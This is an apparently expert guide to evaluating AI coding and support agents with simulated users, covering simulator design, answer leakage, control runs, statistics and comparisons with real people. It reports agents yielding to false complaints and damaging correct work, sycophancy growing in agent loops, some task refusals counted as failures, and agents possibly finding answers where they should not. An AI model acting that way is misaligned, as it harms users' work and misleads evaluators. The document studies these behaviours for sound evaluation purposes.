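For tasks without recorded sessions, the evaluator has to simulate the user, usually by giving a language model a goal, some facts and a set of rules. The evaluator must decide what the simulated user knows, when and how it speaks, and how often it is right. A poor choice can make the test too easy, too hard or different for each agent.

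| Choice | Too easy if she | Too hard if she | Different for each agent if she |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she knows | Names the faulty function | Never mentions something the tests require | Sees one agent's changes but not another's |
| When she speaks | Reports every failure at once | Stays silent while the agent builds on a mistake | Gives details only to agents that ask |
| How she speaks | Describes every problem precisely | Is vaguer than real users are | Words the same complaint more clearly for one agent |
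| How often she is right | Never makes a mistake | Often blames the wrong cause | Makes her mistakes in one agent's runs only |

The differences in the last column aren't always flaws. A simulated user who gives details only on request is the right design for an evaluator who wants to reward good questions. The test is unfair when the difference comes from the simulator rather than from anything the agent did.

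*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) shows how much the user's knowledge affects recovery. Agents worked through chains of 20 programming requests, and hidden tests checked each one. In one experiment, an agent that failed a request received only a message that verification had failed, repeated after each unsuccessful repair. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their failures after one such message and 54–59% after eight. Naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three of these messages. Two benchmarks could therefore report very different recovery rates for the same agent just because one benchmark's user knows more than the other's.

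Knowledge also determines which faults a simulated user can find. Shea, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, tested a company's sales agent with simulated customers. Those with access to the company's product information uncovered 38.6 different faults on average, while those without it uncovered 13.6 and real people 14.0. Well-informed customers are useful for finding bugs before release, but they would exaggerate how many faults ordinary customers notice. (A language model compiled the lists of faults, and in a check about a quarter of its entries didn't match those of human experts.)

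Simulated users seem to be better at deciding when to object than at giving the right reason. In *TellOnce* (2026), a simulated user objects when a coding agent violates one of a researcher's preferences. The study compared the simulator's decisions with 790 judgments from five real researchers. The simulator objected in 95.3% of the cases that called for a correction, and 86.4% of its objections were justified. But its message conveyed the right preference in only 66.8% of the cases that called for a correction, so an agent could follow the message and still not do what the researcher wanted.

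### UserSWE: the same facts in eight styles

*UserSWE*, which Tencent researchers published in October 2026, separates what the user says from how the user says it. It has 72 bug-fixing tasks from 42 code repositories. Fifty come from benchmarks that state the task once. The other 22 each combine two linked bug reports, and the user mentions the second bug only after the agent has fixed the first.

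Each task has a fixed pool of information that the user can draw on. It contains a clear description of the symptom, a vague description of it, a correct hint about the cause, and a plausible but wrong hint. The researchers exclude any name that first appears in the maintainer's fix, because it could give away the solution.

Tests run after every turn, and then the simulated user replies. If the agent asked a question, the simulated user answers it. Otherwise, it raises the most serious failure that a user could see, then any important missing behaviour, then edge cases.

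The simulated user's style depends on how clearly she describes the symptom and what she believes about the cause. For example, suppose exported dates come out a day early because the code converts the timezone twice. A clear user who is right about the cause reports the early dates and says she suspects a double conversion, while a vague user with no theory says only that the export looks wrong.

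To find out how common each style is, the researchers had a language model label 20,859 sessions from a commercial coding assistant. The table shows how users opened the 13,530 sessions that changed code. The remaining 1.35% fit none of the eight styles.

| Symptom | No cause given | Correct cause | Off-target cause | Wrong cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 52.98% | 19.03% | 0.90% | 1.46% |
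| Vague | 22.93% | 0.91% | 0.20% | 0.24% |

An "off-target" user drops her theory when the agent argues against it, while a "wrong" user keeps hers until the agent produces a test, a reproduction of the bug or a fact from the code.

Real users also change style during a session. The researchers measured these changes and sampled a sequence of styles for each task in advance, so every agent faces the same sequence. They checked the model's labels by reading ten sessions per category and agreed with the model each time. That is encouraging, but with only ten sessions checked, the error rate in any one category could still be as high as about a quarter.

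#### The leader depends on the number of turns

The researchers tested 11 agents. For the top four and the weakest, the table shows the share of tasks solved within a given number of turns and the length-discounted pass rate.

| Agent's model | 1 turn | 2 turns | 4 turns | 8 turns | Discounted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 76.4% | 80.6% | 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 76.4% | 0.593 |
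| Grok 4.6 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 66.7% | 80.6% | 0.569 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 70.8% | 81.9% | 0.561 |
| Kimi K3 | 18.1% | 27.8% | 44.4% | 56.9% | 0.391 |

Fable 5.1 leads after one turn and Astra after eight, while Opus 5 leads at most points in between. Fable's early lead is probably real, because on a separate set of 42 tasks stated once, it solved 78.6% and Opus 5 solved 64.3%. Fable might have scored higher in conversation, because it refused some tasks and the researchers counted refusals as failures.

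Astra's lead in final success is much weaker evidence, because it comes down to one task (59 tasks, or 81.9%, against 58, or 80.6%). Of the 55 pairs of agents, only five differed in final success by more than chance would explain, while 17 differed by that much in the discounted rate. The agents also ran in different harnesses (Astra in Codex, the two Claude models in Claude Code), so the results don't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

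The one-turn scores look low partly because 22 of the 72 tasks have two bugs and can't be solved in one turn. Fable solved 23 tasks in one turn, which is 31.9% of all 72 tasks and 46% of the 50 that could be solved in one turn.

The rise after the first turn also reflects new requirements from the user, not only how well agents recover from mistakes. In one task, the user first asks for a way to get a generated date as text. The agent adds one, the tests fail, and she says that the format has to be selectable. The agent makes it selectable, and she then complains that calls using an argument named "pattern" are still rejected. Once the agent supports that argument, the tests pass. She had never mentioned the argument before, so her last message added a requirement and the agent had no mistake to recover from.

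#### An ideal user and a realistic one

Many simulated users describe every problem clearly and know its cause. Users began that way in only 19.03% of the code-changing sessions, and they kept it up for five turns in a row on the same issue in 0.72%. To measure the effect of this difference, the researchers ran four agents on the 50 single-bug tasks, both with a user who was always clear and correct and with the realistic user, whose behavior changes.

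| Agent's model | Discounted rate, ideal user | Discounted rate, realistic user | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.668 | −0.020 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.656 | 0.580 | −0.076 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.628 | 0.562 | −0.066 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.428 | 0.470 | +0.042 |

Three of the four agents did worse with the realistic user, while Kimi K3 improved. The ranking stayed the same, but Opus 5's lead over Astra grew from 0.03 to 0.09. These results suggest that an ideal user makes the test slightly too easy and helps some agents more than others. Kimi K3's improvement is a reason for caution, though, and with 50 tasks, changes this small may be partly luck.

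The results on the full set of 72 tasks are consistent with this. Fable 5.1 averaged 0.656 on the 55 tasks that open with a clear symptom and 0.388 on the 17 that open with a vague one, whereas DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored slightly higher on the vague tasks than on the clear ones. However, the two groups contain different tasks, and for nine of the 11 agents the gap between them is smaller than two standard errors.

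#### Two models check each verdict

After each turn, one model reads the test results, writes a verdict and drafts the user's next message. A second model from another company can rewrite the verdict or the message before it takes effect. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 swap these roles between tasks.

The reviewing model rewrote 40.9% of the decisions. A rewrite may change only the evidence or the next message, so this figure is not the share of verdicts that were wrong. In one case, the reviewer kept the verdict but removed grading details from the message the agent was about to receive. Even so, the reviewer rated 87.4% of its objections as major or critical, and a benchmark with a single model in this role would have missed all of these problems.

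GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 62.4% of the decisions it reviewed, and Opus 5 rewrote 25.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol may be the stricter reviewer, or Opus 5 may write worse drafts. The data can't separate these explanations because each model reviewed only the other's drafts. Both models are also among the 11 agents under test. Swapping their roles reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

When a test rejects a correct solution, the models can also propose a change to the test. In one case, the agent had written the same battery-level function as the maintainer but under a different name, so the test failed. The rewritten test has to pass on the agent's code and fail on the original code, without any regressions, and the reviewer has to agree that it checks the same behaviour. About half of the requests (51.2%) met all these conditions.

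### When the persona changes the task

A persona can affect what solution a user needs as well as how they word a message. A shop owner who can't install software needs a different solution from a senior engineer, even if both report the same bug. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) turns such circumstances into requirements that a verifier can check. For example, a student might need an explanation of the repair, and a first-time contributor might need a patch that leaves other people's changes alone.

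The benchmark's public version has 100 tasks, each with one persona and one to three extra requirements. A run passes only if the program works and the agent meets all of those requirements. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, passed 48%. To measure the persona's effect, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna in three conditions:

| Condition | Program works | Persona's requirements met | Both |
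|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements revealed gradually | 24% | 50% | 19% |
| Requirements all in the first message | 26% | 51% | 20% |
| No persona | 45% | – | 45% |

Learning the requirements late made almost no difference, but never learning them seems to have hurt a lot, since even the share of working programs fell from 45% to 24%.

The true effect is probably smaller than the measured one. Wang and colleagues looked for tasks that GPT-6 Luna solved without the persona and failed with it, then measured the effect on the same model. Some of those failures must have been bad luck, but selecting tasks this way attributes them to the persona. Measuring the effect on a model that wasn't used to select the tasks would give a fairer estimate.

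The results for individual roles are also hard to interpret. GPT-6 Luna passed three of four tasks with founders, two of 20 with students and none with designers. The designers had harder tasks, but their demands may not have been harder to meet. GPT-6 Luna met their extra requirements in four of the five graded cases, and failed because the programs themselves didn't work.

In one session, a simulator's faulty view of the work led to unnecessary turns. The agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, had made the repair and its tests passed, but the simulated user saw an empty list of changes and asked for fresh evidence three times. The agent inspected the same files again each time and reran the tests twice. The agent passed in the end, but scoring it by the number of user messages would have counted the extra turns against it.

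### When the user is wrong

A user can be right that something is broken but wrong about why. Suppose the numbered pages in the web shop show some products twice. The developer blames the database query, but the cause is an outdated cache. The bug remains if the agent obeys her and rewrites the query, or if it checks the query, finds it correct and dismisses her complaint. A good agent reproduces the duplicates, traces them to the cache and tells her what it found.

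Current evidence suggests that agents tend to obey users. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) notes that many problem reports in SWE-bench include the user's own theory of the cause, and that wrong theories often mislead agents. Some of its tasks therefore give a reasonable but incorrect explanation, to test whether the agent relies on the evidence from its tools instead. *XYEval* (2026) finds that agents also follow plausible but bad advice.

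*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests agents that have finished a task correctly and then receive a message saying they got it wrong. It scores the agents' changes to the files rather than their replies, because a model can recognise that a claim is false and still act on it. The study reports that agents respond by damaging correct work.

Cuadron and Gupta's results are more reassuring. They randomly rejected correct submissions in 100 chains with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the work still passed after about 98% of the needless repair rounds. So *b*, the chance that a message spoils finished work, was about 0.02 per false alarm.

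Even a small *b* adds up over a long project. If all 20 submissions in a chain are correct and the user rejects two of them, the chance of at least one breakage is about 4%. If she rejects ten, it is about 18%. This fits Cuadron and Gupta's results, in which rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of completed chains by at most two percentage points, while rejecting every other one cancelled most of the benefit of having a checker.

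The type of message may explain why these agents did so little damage. An agent told only "Verification failed" can look for a fault, find none and leave the code alone, whereas a specific accusation gives it something to change. A study could test this by sending both kinds of message about the same correct work.

Agents also struggle to tell whether an accusation is true. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to review finished code, half of it wrong, and the models were right only 53% of the time. Seven models accepted at least 77% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected at least 41% of the correct ones.

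Long interactions may make the problem worse. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that feedback loops and prompts to reconsider made models give in more often than they did in a single exchange. A false claim can also outlast the conversation if the agent saves it to memory. In one set of tasks from *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), later work failed in 43.4% of cases when the agent had saved the user's mistaken claim and in 17.8% when it hadn't.

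An evaluator needs true and false complaints in the same test, because an agent with a fixed habit can get a perfect score on either kind alone:

| Agent's habit | The complaint is true | The complaint is false |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every complaint | Tries to repair the fault | May damage correct work |
| Dismisses every complaint | Leaves the fault in place | Keeps the correct work |
| Checks first | Repairs the fault | Keeps the work and explains why |

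For the fairest comparison, the evaluator sends the agent the same message about two versions of the code, only one of which has the fault. The evaluator reports how often the agent repairs the faulty version and how often it damages the correct one.

A realistic mix of users makes too few mistakes to test how agents handle mistaken corrections. Users named a mistaken cause at the start of only 2.8% of the sessions behind *UserSWE*, which would be about two of its 72 tasks. Mistaken corrections therefore need their own set of tasks, with results reported separately from the main score.

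### How simulated users compare with real ones

Two studies from 2026 replaced a simulated user with people and kept everything else the same. Both used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer asks an agent to change an order or a flight booking. A program then checks the final state of the company's database.

#### Lost in Simulation

For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person played the customer in four of 18 online shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, based on success rates from 0% to 100% over five runs with a simulated customer.

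The average success rate with the simulated customer was therefore 50% by design. With the American participants it was 45.2%, which is fairly close, but larger errors in both directions partly cancel out in the average. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where the simulated customer never did, and only 39.0% of the time on the tasks where it succeeded in 60% of runs.

Some of this mismatch comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so some tasks at the 0% level were probably easier than they looked. A second set of simulated runs on the same tasks would show how much of the mismatch remains.

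GPT-4o's success rate across all 115 shopping tasks also depended on which model simulated the customer. It was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

The simulated customer represented some people better than others. The agent's success rate with the simulated customer differed from its rate with real people by an average of 11.7 percentage points across the difficulty levels for white speakers of Standard American English, and by 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the Black speakers, in 39.4% of conversations compared with 50.6% for the white speakers. A benchmark with one standard simulated user would not reveal that difference.

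Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with the simulated customer and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with the simulated customer and 24.5% of those with people. In 62.2% of the failures with people, they blamed the person alone, often because the person had misunderstood something or partly followed an instruction. Real customers also misunderstand things, but these participants were following a script about somebody else's order, which probably led to mistakes they wouldn't make with their own.

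#### Mind the Sim2Real Gap

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 shopping and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, at up to 77.8%.

One reason is that simulated customers volunteer more information. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The real participant typed only a name and a postcode, later wrote "I am not sure" when asked to identify the order, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, wrote full sentences, confirmed the exact request and finished in three turns.

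GPT-4o's tone also differed from people's. Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% were three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%. When the agent looked up the wrong flight booking, one participant repeated "Wrong reservation", whereas GPT-4o apologised and suggested another way forward.

Asking the model to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, but it now expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. People compared with one another score 92.7. Seshadri and colleagues tried a simpler instruction to be less polite, which brought the simulated customer closer to some groups of people and further from others.

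The people also disagreed with the automatic check. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Passing the check is therefore a poor measure of whether a customer is satisfied. The check may still have been right about these conversations, since some of the people may have missed a real error in the database.

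#### What these comparisons leave open

Both studies found that simulated users usually make agents look better than they are with people. This matters less for choosing between agents if all of them gain by the same amount. Neither study can show whether they do, because each had people work with only one agent. The small experiment in *UserSWE* with ideal and realistic users suggests that the gains are unequal, but it compares two simulated users without testing either against people.

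They also provide little evidence about corrections. Zhou and colleagues counted angry words and changes of approach over whole conversations, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. Customer service also differs from programming, where the user can inspect the work and may know more than the agent. For coding, the closest evidence is the study of SWE-WhatIf, in which 16 people said about half of their simulated replies sounded like them.

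### When to pay for a study with people

A simulated user is good enough for finding bugs, for checking that a new version hasn't become worse and for discarding agents that are far behind. An evaluator needs people to support claims such as these:

- users will finish a certain share of their tasks with this agent;
- one of two agents with similar simulated scores is better for users;
- the agent saves users time or effort, or leaves them satisfied;
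- the agent works equally well for beginners and experts, or for speakers of different dialects.

Agreement between several simulated users is a useful check, but it can't replace a comparison with real people, because language models can all be too polite and too well informed in the same way.

These evaluations mainly require people's time. Seshadri and colleagues recruited roughly 340 participants for 35 to 40 minutes each, about 210 hours in total, to test one agent on 18 tasks. In *UserSWE*, checking the simulated user's messages for all 72 tasks took 50 hours. Running the two models that judge the work and write the messages then cost roughly 65 to 130 yuan (about $10 to $20) per task for each agent.

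Coding sessions take longer and need participants who are harder to find. Suppose two agents have success rates near 50% and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points. The standard formula gives about 390 sessions per agent. At an hour per session and $60 an hour, the study would cost about $47,000. Detecting a 20-point difference takes only about 100 sessions per agent, or about $12,000 for both. Giving both agents the same tasks reduces these numbers somewhat, but the same person can't do a task twice, because she would already know the answer.

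Zhou and colleagues recommend a cheaper combination, in which the evaluator uses simulated users to compare all the agents, then has people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reports whether the ranking stays the same. For a study of corrections, that set should include tasks on which the agents usually fail at first, since a person has nothing to correct when the agent succeeds. The evaluator can also use the recorded conversations to improve the simulated user, but must set some aside to test the improved version.

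## Set the controls and read conflicting results

Suppose an agent fails a task, the user objects, and the agent's next attempt passes. The objection may have told the agent what to fix, or the agent may have needed only another try. A recovery rate counts both cases as repairs, so an evaluator who wants to know whether the correction helped also needs runs in which the agent retries without it.

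### Five runs from one saved failure

The comparison starts from a saved failure, meaning the files and conversation as they were when the agent ended its turn and the verifier found a fault. The evaluator makes five copies of it and changes only what happens next in each. The table uses invented counts for 100 saved failures.

| Run | What the agent gets | Repaired | Difference from the row above |
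|---|---|---|---|
| No message | Nothing, and the verifier runs again | 1 | – |
| Continue | "Continue." | 12 | Another attempt |
| Vague objection | "That's still not right." | 21 | Knowing that something is wrong |
| Specific correction | "I asked for numbered pages, and this list scrolls." | 46 | The content of the correction |
| Fresh start | The original files and request, plus the correction | 54 | No earlier history to deal with |

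An evaluator with only the fourth row would report a recovery rate of 46%. The other rows suggest that about 12 of those repairs would have happened without an objection, and another nine after any objection, regardless of its content. That leaves about 25 that depended on what the user said.

The first row should be close to zero because nobody has changed the work. A higher number means the tests give different results on the same files. If the evaluator saves the failure in the middle of a turn, the agent carries on without a message, and the row shows how often it catches the error on its own. InterruptBench's run without the user's update is this kind of comparison.

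"Continue" isn't fully neutral, since it may suggest that the work is unfinished. For its second pass without feedback, *Trace2Eval* (2026) repeated the original request word for word, but this also reminds the agent what the user wanted. That pass raised the average score in every configuration, and feedback from the grading raised scores further. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed both gains to the feedback.

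In *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026), by contrast, another attempt did not help on one coding task. The pass rate stayed at 0.143 whether the agent simply continued or got generic feedback, although the generic feedback made it rewrite a lot of code. The pass rate rose to 0.469 when the agent got a report of the specific errors. The two studies are compatible because the second one started from states in which the agent had settled on a wrong solution, so a plain retry was unlikely to work.

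#### A correction for the wrong problem

A specific correction is longer and sounds better informed than a vague one, and either quality might make the agent work harder. A sixth run can test this by sending an equally detailed correction for a different failure. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) uses three conditions, in which the model that edits the agent sees the failure it should repair, another failure of the same category, or one from a different category.

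*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) studied models that write programs for tasks such as lifting and stacking. Feedback for the right type of failure did no better than feedback for a different type (a difference of −0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.3 to 4.8). However, the interval includes a benefit of almost five points, and the feedback matched only the broad category of failure, so a correction about the exact fault could do better.

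#### The weight of the earlier history

The fresh start removes both the old conversation and the old files. To separate their effects, the evaluator can add a run that keeps the files but clears the conversation, much as Letta varied what a new agent inherited.

Keeping the old conversation can make recovery less likely. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* found that, across 252 failures, having the model reflect on its failure and repair the program succeeded 45.2 percentage points less often than having it write a new one. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) suggests one reason. Small models become more likely to repeat a failed tool call when they see it in their history. Replacing the call with a note saying only that the first attempt had failed reduced this tendency at least as much as a fuller summary did.

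These are short programs and small models, so starting again loses little work. A coding agent that starts again after two hours discards everything that worked, including details the user had already approved. The evaluator should therefore check whether the fresh start fixed the error and whether it lost any behaviour that worked before.

Starting only from failures also can't show how often a message spoils successful work. To estimate that chance, *b*, the evaluator can send the same messages from some saved successes. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that more detailed feedback can increase disruption as easily as recovery. Explanations tailored to the situation slightly helped Qwen-3-8B with one way of intervening, but made MiniMax-M2.1 substantially worse.

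### Give every run the same allowance

Every run should use the same model, settings and harness, with the same limits on time and tokens from the moment of the copy. Otherwise, a correction may look useful because the agent had more time to work.

FeatureLoop's agents get extra turns as well as extra information, so Feng and colleagues describe their results as comparisons of complete workflows. A fairer control would isolate the effect of the reports by sending one agent "continue" wherever the other gets a report.

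Agents with the same token limit may use different amounts of it. An agent told to continue may look at one file, declare the task done and stop with most of its tokens unused. That is a valid result, but reports should give the tokens used as well as the limit so that readers can interpret it. They should also count new tokens separately from tokens reread from a cache, because an agent with a long history rereads it at every step, while one that starts fresh doesn't.

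The fresh start also has to rebuild whatever already worked. Counting its tokens from the restart helps a user decide what to do now that the first attempt has failed. All five runs include that attempt, so adding its tokens to each total would leave the differences between runs unchanged.

### When the simulated user gives away the answer

In the earlier example, an outdated cache made some products appear twice. A real customer would report the duplicates, but a simulated user who has read the reference solution might write, "Clear the product cache after every price change." If the agent does so and passes, the test has measured its ability to follow an instruction rather than to find a fault. This problem, called leakage, is most likely in the run where the user gives a specific correction.

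A message leaks when it contains something a user could not have learned from the task statement or the program's behaviour, so exact detail isn't always leakage. For example, the user in SWE-Interact dictates a constructor's full signature, including the types, but those details come from the original task statement, so the agent with the single message has them too.

The safest way to prevent leaks is to keep the solution from whoever writes the messages. In FeatureLoop, the model that writes the failure reports receives only the results of the checks and a prepared list of the visible problem behind each failed check. Solutions can also leak through published code, so Feng and colleagues ran their tests on each project's later public history and dropped any task that somebody had already completed there.

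If the simulated user has to see the solution, an evaluator can look for leaks in several ways:

- Search the user's messages for names, values and lines of code that appear in the solution but not in the request, the original project or the program's output.
- Give a helper function in the simulator's copy of the solution a made-up name, such as "marmalade". If the word turns up in a message, the simulator is copying from the solution.
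- Repeat some runs with a simulated user who hasn't seen the solution. A large fall in the recovery rate is a warning, though some of it may come from less accurate complaints.

The search can miss a leak phrased in plain words, such as the advice about the cache, so somebody should also read a sample of messages. All of these checks need a record of what the agent received and when. In PersonaCodeBench, Wang and colleagues distinguish between whether a requirement is in the specification, whether it reaches the agent unchanged and whether the agent fulfils it. An agent that fulfils a requirement before the user mentions it may have guessed well or found the answer somewhere it shouldn't have.

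### Why a strong agent can have a poor recovery rate

An agent that gets the easy tasks right the first time has no errors to recover from on them, so its recovery rate is measured mostly on hard tasks. In this invented example, 50 of 100 tasks are easy to repair and 50 are hard.

| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without help | 60 | 20 |
| Easy failures repaired | 9 of 10 (90%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
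| Hard failures repaired | 9 of 30 (30%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All failures repaired | 18 of 40 (45%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |

The strong agent is better at repairing both kinds of failure, yet its overall recovery rate is lower because three quarters of its failures are hard, compared with half of the weak agent's. Several remedies put the agents back in the right order:

| Remedy | Strong | Weak | Drawback |
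|---|---|---|---|
| Count final success on all tasks | 78% | 60% | Mixes recovery with first attempts |
| Weight easy and hard failures equally | 60% | 50% | Needs a rating of difficulty that doesn't come from these two agents |
| Give both agents one shared set of failures, half of them easy | 60% | 50% | The agents repair mistakes they may not have made |
| Use only tasks that both agents failed | 45% | 35% | Leaves few tasks, mostly hard ones |

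(The last two rows assume that the repair rates stay the same. The last also assumes that the weak agent fails every task the strong one fails.)

FeatureLoop's results may include a real case of this. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired four of 47 failed stages (8.5%) and Grok 4.6 repaired 18 of 73 (24.7%), although Sol completed more tasks. There were nine tasks that no model completed, and they make up a larger share of Sol's 23 runs with failure reports than of Grok's 33. Sol succeeded after a report in five of those 23 runs (22%) and Grok in 11 of its 33 (33%). Without the nine tasks, the figures are five of 14 (36%) and 11 of 24 (46%). Excluding them reduces Grok's lead only from about 12 percentage points to ten, so they don't explain most of it. With so few runs, the lead could also be due to chance.

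Researchers can test agents on the same set of failures even when the work spans a whole desktop. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs of long computer tasks from six agents. They traced each failure to the action that caused it, repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes and replayed the run to a point 0 to 25 steps after that action. This produced 2,250 states from which any agent can take over. Nobody tells the agent that there is an error. The highest rate of noticing the error was 44.0%, and the highest rate of completing the task in at least one of three attempts was 25.5%.

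Shared failures also have a selection problem. Hu and colleagues report that Kimi-K3 solves 66.9% of tasks in a related benchmark from a clean start but notices at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. Those runs exclude the errors that Kimi-K3 caught and fixed the first time, so 18.5% is too low an estimate of how often it notices its mistakes in general.

### How much a score of 72.1% can tell

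GPT-6 Astra completed 44 of FeatureLoop's 61 tasks, or 72.1%. Another 61 tasks of the same kind would probably give a different score. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, has these limits:

(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *s* is the observed share, *n* is the number of tasks and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *s* = 0.721 and *n* = 61, the interval runs from 59.8% to 81.8%. Four other models completed 43 tasks, and their intervals run from 58.1% to 80.4%. A true rate of 65% lies inside the interval of every model in the study except Hy3, so most of the ranking is uncertain.

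The formula treats every result as independent, so its interval is too narrow when results are pooled. Across all 12 models, agents completed 469 of 732 runs, for which the formula would give an interval of roughly 61% to 68%. But the models all ran the same 61 tasks, which came from only 34 repositories. Feng and colleagues resampled whole repositories instead and got an interval of 53.8% to 72.8%, almost three times as wide.

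#### Repeating runs

In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026), about 9% of outcomes changed between identical runs, even though the model wrote its answer without running any code. Long runs with many actions give chance more opportunities to affect the outcome.

Repeating each task reduces this noise but isn't a substitute for adding tasks. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half of 61 tasks and a 30% chance on the rest. The margin of error on its average is about 12 percentage points with one run per task and about nine with five. More runs can't bring it below 7.5 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the benchmark.

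#### Comparing task by task

Comparing two agents, or two of the five runs, on the same tasks removes much of that remaining uncertainty. The evaluator sets aside the tasks on which both succeed or both fail and counts the rest. When Feng and colleagues added failure reports, Grok 4.6 gained 16 tasks and lost none. If the reports made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about three times in 100,000. GPT-6 Astra gained five tasks and lost three. A split at least that uneven would occur about 73% of the time even if the reports made no difference, so its 3.3-point rise is no evidence that they helped.

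The same method shows how many saved failures the five runs need. In the first table, a vague objection repaired 21 failures and "continue" repaired 12. Suppose the objection repaired 15 failures that "continue" didn't, and "continue" repaired six that the objection didn't. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. Even 100 failures are barely enough to detect a nine-point effect. Several failures from one task also provide less evidence than the same number from different tasks.

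### Why a user halves the scores in one benchmark and raises them in another

Raghavendra and colleagues found that working through a simulated user roughly halved the best scores in SWE-Interact. In FeatureLoop, all 12 models did better with a user. Both comparisons start from a complete specification in one message and use the same final checks in each condition, so the results look contradictory.

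| | SWE-Interact | FeatureLoop |
|---|---|---|
| Opening request | Short and vague | One stage that the agent can build and the checks can test |
| Later requirements | The simulated user words them and may forget one | Prepared messages ask for whatever doesn't work yet |
| Failures | The user reads the code but can't run it | In one condition, checks run and the user reports up to two problems at a time |
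| End of the work | The agent submits, normally after the user approves | The evaluator goes through every stage |
| Baseline | A task that its authors wrote as a single message | The full specification of a task designed in stages |
| Best model's score | 50.7% alone, 26.7% with the user | 59.0% alone, 72.1% with the user |

Failure reports can't be the whole explanation, because in FeatureLoop, requesting the work in stages raised success about as much as the reports did. Reports might also have helped in SWE-Interact, where the user couldn't run the program to find technical bugs.

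Extra work doesn't explain the difference either. Agents used far more tokens with a user in both benchmarks, but their scores rose in one and fell in the other.

The decision to stop matters for models such as Kimi K2.6, which FeatureLoop's evaluator wouldn't have allowed to submit so early. But it can't explain the results of Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, whose scores fell the most even though they addressed nearly all the goals before stopping.

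That leaves the way requirements reach the agent, which seems the most likely main cause. In SWE-Interact, the simulated user restates the requirements and can omit an exact detail that the tests require. This is less likely in FeatureLoop because its messages and tests come from the same specification. SWE-Interact also requires the agent to save a plan and commit each revision, and the effect of this is unknown.

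The number of messages may also matter. SWE-Interact's runs averaged about seven user messages, while 33 of FeatureLoop's 61 tasks have only two stages. On FeatureLoop's nine TypeScript tasks, most of which have five or six stages, staged requests without failure reports didn't help (11 successes in 108 runs, against 13 with the full specification). These tasks were also the hardest, so this is only weak evidence that the number of messages matters.

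The two studies show that their complete set-ups have opposite effects on the models they tested, but not which feature is responsible. No model appears in both studies. The explanations above fit the results, but nobody has tested them by changing one feature at a time.

#### The 2025 finding that models get lost

SWE-Interact's result resembles an earlier finding about chatbots. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) cut complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per message. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. The simulated user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight.

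Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39%. The models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then stick to their wrong answers. All 15 are now old, but the study's controls are still useful. In one control, which SWE-Interact lacks, the models got all the pieces in one message as a list. They kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording had lost little information.

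Laban and colleagues also measured how the earlier conversation affects performance. In one version, the user ended the conversation by restating everything, so the last message contained as much information as the list did. On four kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 76.6% this way and 90.9% with the list alone. The earlier conversation lowered the score by about 14 points, and the fresh start tests for the same effect in an agent.

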